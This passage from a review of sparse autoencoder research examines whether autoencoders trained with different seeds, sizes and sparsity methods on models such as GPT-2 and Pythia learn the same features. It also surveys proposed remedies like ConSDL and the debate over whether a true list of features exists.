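The order of the atoms is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their atoms first. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. They ran it once on the atoms and once on the encoder's directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. This is a demanding standard, since in Llama's 4,096 dimensions the closest of 131,072 random directions to a given atom would have a cosine of only about 0.07 with it.

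On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, two autoencoders with 32,768 atoms shared 42% of their features. The cosine similarities between paired features formed two groups, close matches and pairs with little in common. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders, and about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so some features reappear almost every time and others hardly ever.

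Features that don't recur across training runs have lower interpretability scores on average, but many are still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well. The feature matched to it in another run responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses features that people would find interesting.

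Dictionaries that were larger or allowed more features to be active at once had less overlap between seeds. Longer training increased the overlap.

### Stable features do most of the work

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders (k = 64) on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms. For every feature of one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable.

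Gerasimov and colleagues tested which features matter more by setting some of them to zero. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones). Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. This is good evidence that the stable features carry most of the useful signal in ordinary text, but weaker evidence about features that matter only in rare situations, which may be the ones a safety researcher is looking for.

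The automatic descriptions of stable and unstable features also differ. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the description, GPT-5 could tell with 88% accuracy whether a feature was stable.

### A fixed plane with movable axes

An unstable feature need not be noise. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a language model represents times of day as points on a circle of radius 1. The circle lies in a plane, with midnight at 0 degrees, 6 a.m. at 90 degrees and so on. One autoencoder has three atoms in this plane, pointing to midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Another has atoms for 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m. Both can represent 2 a.m. exactly:

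2 a.m. = 1.15 · midnight + 0.58 · 8 a.m.

2 a.m. = 1.15 · 4 a.m. + 0.58 · 8 p.m.

The two codes have the same error, number of atoms and coefficients. Over the whole day, neither dictionary has an advantage, so the random starting weights determine which one training finds. Each atom is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary, a cosine of 0.5, so none would count as a match. But all six atoms lie in the same plane, so comparing planes instead of atoms would show perfect agreement. ICA has the same problem with two Gaussian sources.

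Dictionaries that differed by a smaller rotation would still pass the 0.7 threshold. With more than two dimensions, the atoms can turn in more directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed with artificial data that this can happen. They generated vectors in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

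If the same mechanism is at work in GPT-2, the unstable atoms of different runs should span similar subspaces, and they do. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms described another run's unstable atoms almost as well as the other run's own main directions did. However, the subspace is much larger than a plane. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable atoms fill 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable atoms. Activations also vary more along some directions than others, which could by itself cause the atoms of every run to span similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises from movable axes.

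### Is ReLU more consistent than TopK?

Paulo and Belrose found that on GPT-2, ReLU autoencoders with an ℓ1 penalty had more features in common across seeds than TopK autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, but also that the ReLU version explained less of the variance:

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
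| ReLU with ℓ1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Song and colleagues found the opposite with Pythia-160M. TopK was among the most consistent types, with an average cosine of 0.80 between matched atoms. The standard ReLU version was less consistent because it had many rarely active atoms, which match badly and lower the average.

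Near-copies of the same atom, which are common in ReLU dictionaries, also complicate the comparison. They make it easier to find a match, especially in Gerasimov and colleagues' test, where several atoms can have the same partner. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types across four models and found almost no difference, with average cosines of 0.74 for ReLU and 0.73 for TopK. Neither type seems more consistent in general.

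More training doesn't remove the problem. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the proportion of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Proposed causes and remedies

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, blame three properties of the usual design:

- Coefficients can't be negative, so a dictionary often needs two opposite atoms for a single direction.
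- Atoms that are active together may be too similar for the data to determine which of them a vector uses.
- The encoder is too simple to find the best code.

Their identifiable SAE addresses the first two. It keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values and has a penalty that pushes atoms competing for the same activation towards right angles with each other. A second version also has an encoder with five steps instead of one.

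They measured the consistency of the codes as well as the atoms, because two runs can learn the same dictionary but encode the same vector differently. For each vector, they took the features active in either run and calculated the proportion active in both. On one artificial dataset, this overlap was 11% for TopK and 99.7% with all three changes.

The results on Pythia-160M were much more mixed. Signed coefficients alone, the simplest change, improved consistency the most, raising the average cosine between matched atoms from 0.813 to 0.873 and the overlap from 40% to 63%. Adding the penalty lowered these figures to 0.858 and 53%. Adding the five-step encoder as well lowered them to 0.797 and 38%, slightly below ordinary TopK, although this version had the lowest reconstruction error. When Choi and colleagues retested the identifiable SAE on four models, the correlation between its coefficients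 across seeds was 0.43, compared with 0.69 for TopK.

Wang and colleagues tried to make different runs learn the features in the same order. During training, their ordered autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation from only the first few atoms in the dictionary, and the number of atoms varies. The most useful atoms therefore move to the front. On artificial data, the average cosine similarity between runs rose from 0.572 to 0.664, and the average cosine similarity with the true atoms rose from 0.479 to 0.814.

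On Gemma 2 2B, they compared it with a Matryoshka SAE, a related design that orders only groups of atoms. The ordered version had a more consistent order, and its first thousand or so features were more stable. Over all 4,096 features, though, it was less stable on average, and its reconstructions were slightly worse. The Hungarian algorithm matches atoms regardless of their order, so a consistent order is convenient but matters less than whether the atoms themselves agree.

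A remedy that takes less compute is to penalize the squared size of the autoencoder's weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that on Pythia-70M this raised the proportion of live features shared across seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the features died. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 were left, and 35% of those is about 600 shared features, compared with at most 330 before. So most of the improvement in the percentage comes from having a smaller dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 atoms would learn similar features, but they didn't test this.

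Another option is to let runs differ and combine them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 atoms that reappeared most often. After some further training, the new dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary one. This method requires training several autoencoders to produce a single dictionary.

### Searching for every code again

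Choi and colleagues went back to the approach of the word embedding studies, which had no encoder and searched for each word's code separately. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), repeats three steps:

1. Keep the dictionary fixed and search for the non-negative coefficients of each activation, using the squared error plus an ℓ1 penalty. The search takes 30 steps.
2. Keep the atoms that the search selected, but refit their coefficients without the penalty, which had made them too small.
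3. Keep the coefficients fixed and update the dictionary, with a further penalty on atoms that are active together and too similar.

This is the same kind of alternation as in k-SVD, and orthogonal matching pursuit also refits its coefficients.

An experiment with artificial data shows why a search might help. With 3,072 true atoms, a TopK autoencoder learned the dictionary almost perfectly, but its coefficients had a correlation of only 0.86 with the true ones. Searching for new coefficients with the same dictionary raised the correlation to 0.95. With 12,288 atoms, the learned dictionary was so poor that better coefficients made no difference. Bad coefficients during training may be part of the reason, since each dictionary update relies on them. ConSDL recovered both the atoms and the coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings.

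The gains were smaller on real activations. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and two image models, each with three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. ConSDL raised the average cosine between matched atoms from TopK's 0.73 to 0.84, and the correlation between their coefficients from 0.69 to 0.78. It beat the next-best method on each measure by 1.9% for the atoms and 13.3% for the coefficients. On Pythia-160M, the best of the other methods did about as well as ConSDL.

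Without refitting or the similarity penalty, the search left 9,767 of 12,288 atoms unused on Pythia-160M and reached a consistency of only 0.29. Refitting raised the consistency to 0.84, but the dictionary then contained about 3,200 near-duplicates, which inflate the score. Adding the similarity penalty removed the near-duplicates and lowered the score to 0.81. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many atoms are near-duplicates.

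ConSDL is also slower than TopK. For the largest Pythia dictionary, training took about 10 times as long per token, and computing codes after training took 22 times as long. None of the models had more than about 160 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold for the larger models that people most want to understand.

### Is there a true list of features?

Song and colleagues argue that consistency should be a primary standard for judging autoencoders. If every run produces different features, researchers have to label them again each time, and others can't replicate their findings. Methods that steer a model by changing a feature, or remove a bias by deleting one, also assume that the feature is well defined. Consistency matters even more when the training data are private, because outsiders can't check the features against the data.

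There is some evidence that consistency measures something real. Across Choi and colleagues' artificial settings, the consistency of the atoms correlated at 0.90 with how well they matched the true ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable, but automatic labels could still score well, so consistency can expose a failure that interpretability scores miss.

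Paulo and Belrose, by contrast, regard an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of what the language model uses. People can divide the activation space into categories in many useful ways and then divide those categories further. Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable.

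The two sides disagree less about the facts than it seems from their main results. An average cosine of 0.80 and a 42% share of common features are different measures, and Song and colleagues used a dictionary half the size and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. They also found that consistency was higher for features that were active more often, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest.

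It is harder to tell whether the features that recur are the true ones. Runs can disagree even when each has found the true features. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial experiments, the dictionary had 160 atoms for 80 true features. Every run contained close matches for the true features, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but the runs matched each other at only 0.77 because they filled the spare atoms differently.

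Runs can also agree without showing what the true features are. On Pythia-160M, a ReLU autoencoder had one atom for baseball, while ConSDL had seven related atoms for things like team names, pitching and field positions. A method that found the single atom in every run would be just as consistent as one that found all seven, so we can't use consistency to decide which describes the model better.

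Some of the agreement between runs may come from the training objective. Suppose that a model represents racing cars as the sum of two perpendicular features of length 1, cars and racing, and that racing never occurs without cars. With one atom for each feature, the coefficients of a racing car add up to 2, whereas a single atom halfway between them represents the same vector with a coefficient of 1.41. An ℓ1 penalty therefore favours a separate atom for racing cars, and the cars atom is then used only for other cars. Dorrell (2026) proves more generally, in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, that in an optimal dictionary with an ℓ1 penalty, no feature is active only when another one is. Every run could split "cars" in the same way, even if the language model doesn't split it.

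*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for true features. It assumes that each activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and proves that under suitable conditions a dictionary too small for the whole list still recovers the most common ones. For example, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent one word for both, but would then need another word meaning "no sidewalk" to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient, so even a small vocabulary should contain them.

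The theory predicts that features in a small dictionary will reappear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 atoms had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 atoms.

They also predict that a broad feature that splits as the dictionary grows will reappear once the dictionary is large enough. This happened in some cases, and in three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species) the two largest dictionary sizes were best at recovering the features at every level. Dorrell's result seems to conflict with this, but it assumes an ℓ1 penalty, which penalizes every nonzero coefficient. A limit of K features adds no penalty for a second atom as long as the code stays within the limit. So whether an autoencoder can keep both "cars" and "racing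 cars" may depend on how it enforces sparsity.

Agreement of 70% would be unlikely if the features were arbitrary. But all the dictionaries came from the same kind of training, so a shared bias could still explain part of the agreement.

### Other texts, layers and models

If features belong to the language model, autoencoders trained on different texts should also find the same ones. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on five text collections and found that 26% to 59% of the features matched between any two autoencoders. For PCA directions, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. The unmatched features are consistent with their theory, which says each autoencoder should learn the features most common in its own training texts.

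This comparison uses a single language model. One can't directly compare the directions of atoms from different models, because the models don't share coordinates, but one can check whether two features are active on the same texts. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work that identified corresponding features in models with different architectures, which suggests that some features are not specific to one model.

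The evidence on languages is less direct. Berend's English dictionary also helped to distinguish word senses in 17 other languages, but Berend didn't compare it with dictionaries learned from each of those languages separately.

A shared random seed can also make features look more universal than they are. One study used the Gemma Scope autoencoders to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every autoencoder in that collection had started from the same random seed. Dictionaries that start from the same point may end up with similar atoms for that reason alone, so the seed could explain at least part of the match between layers.
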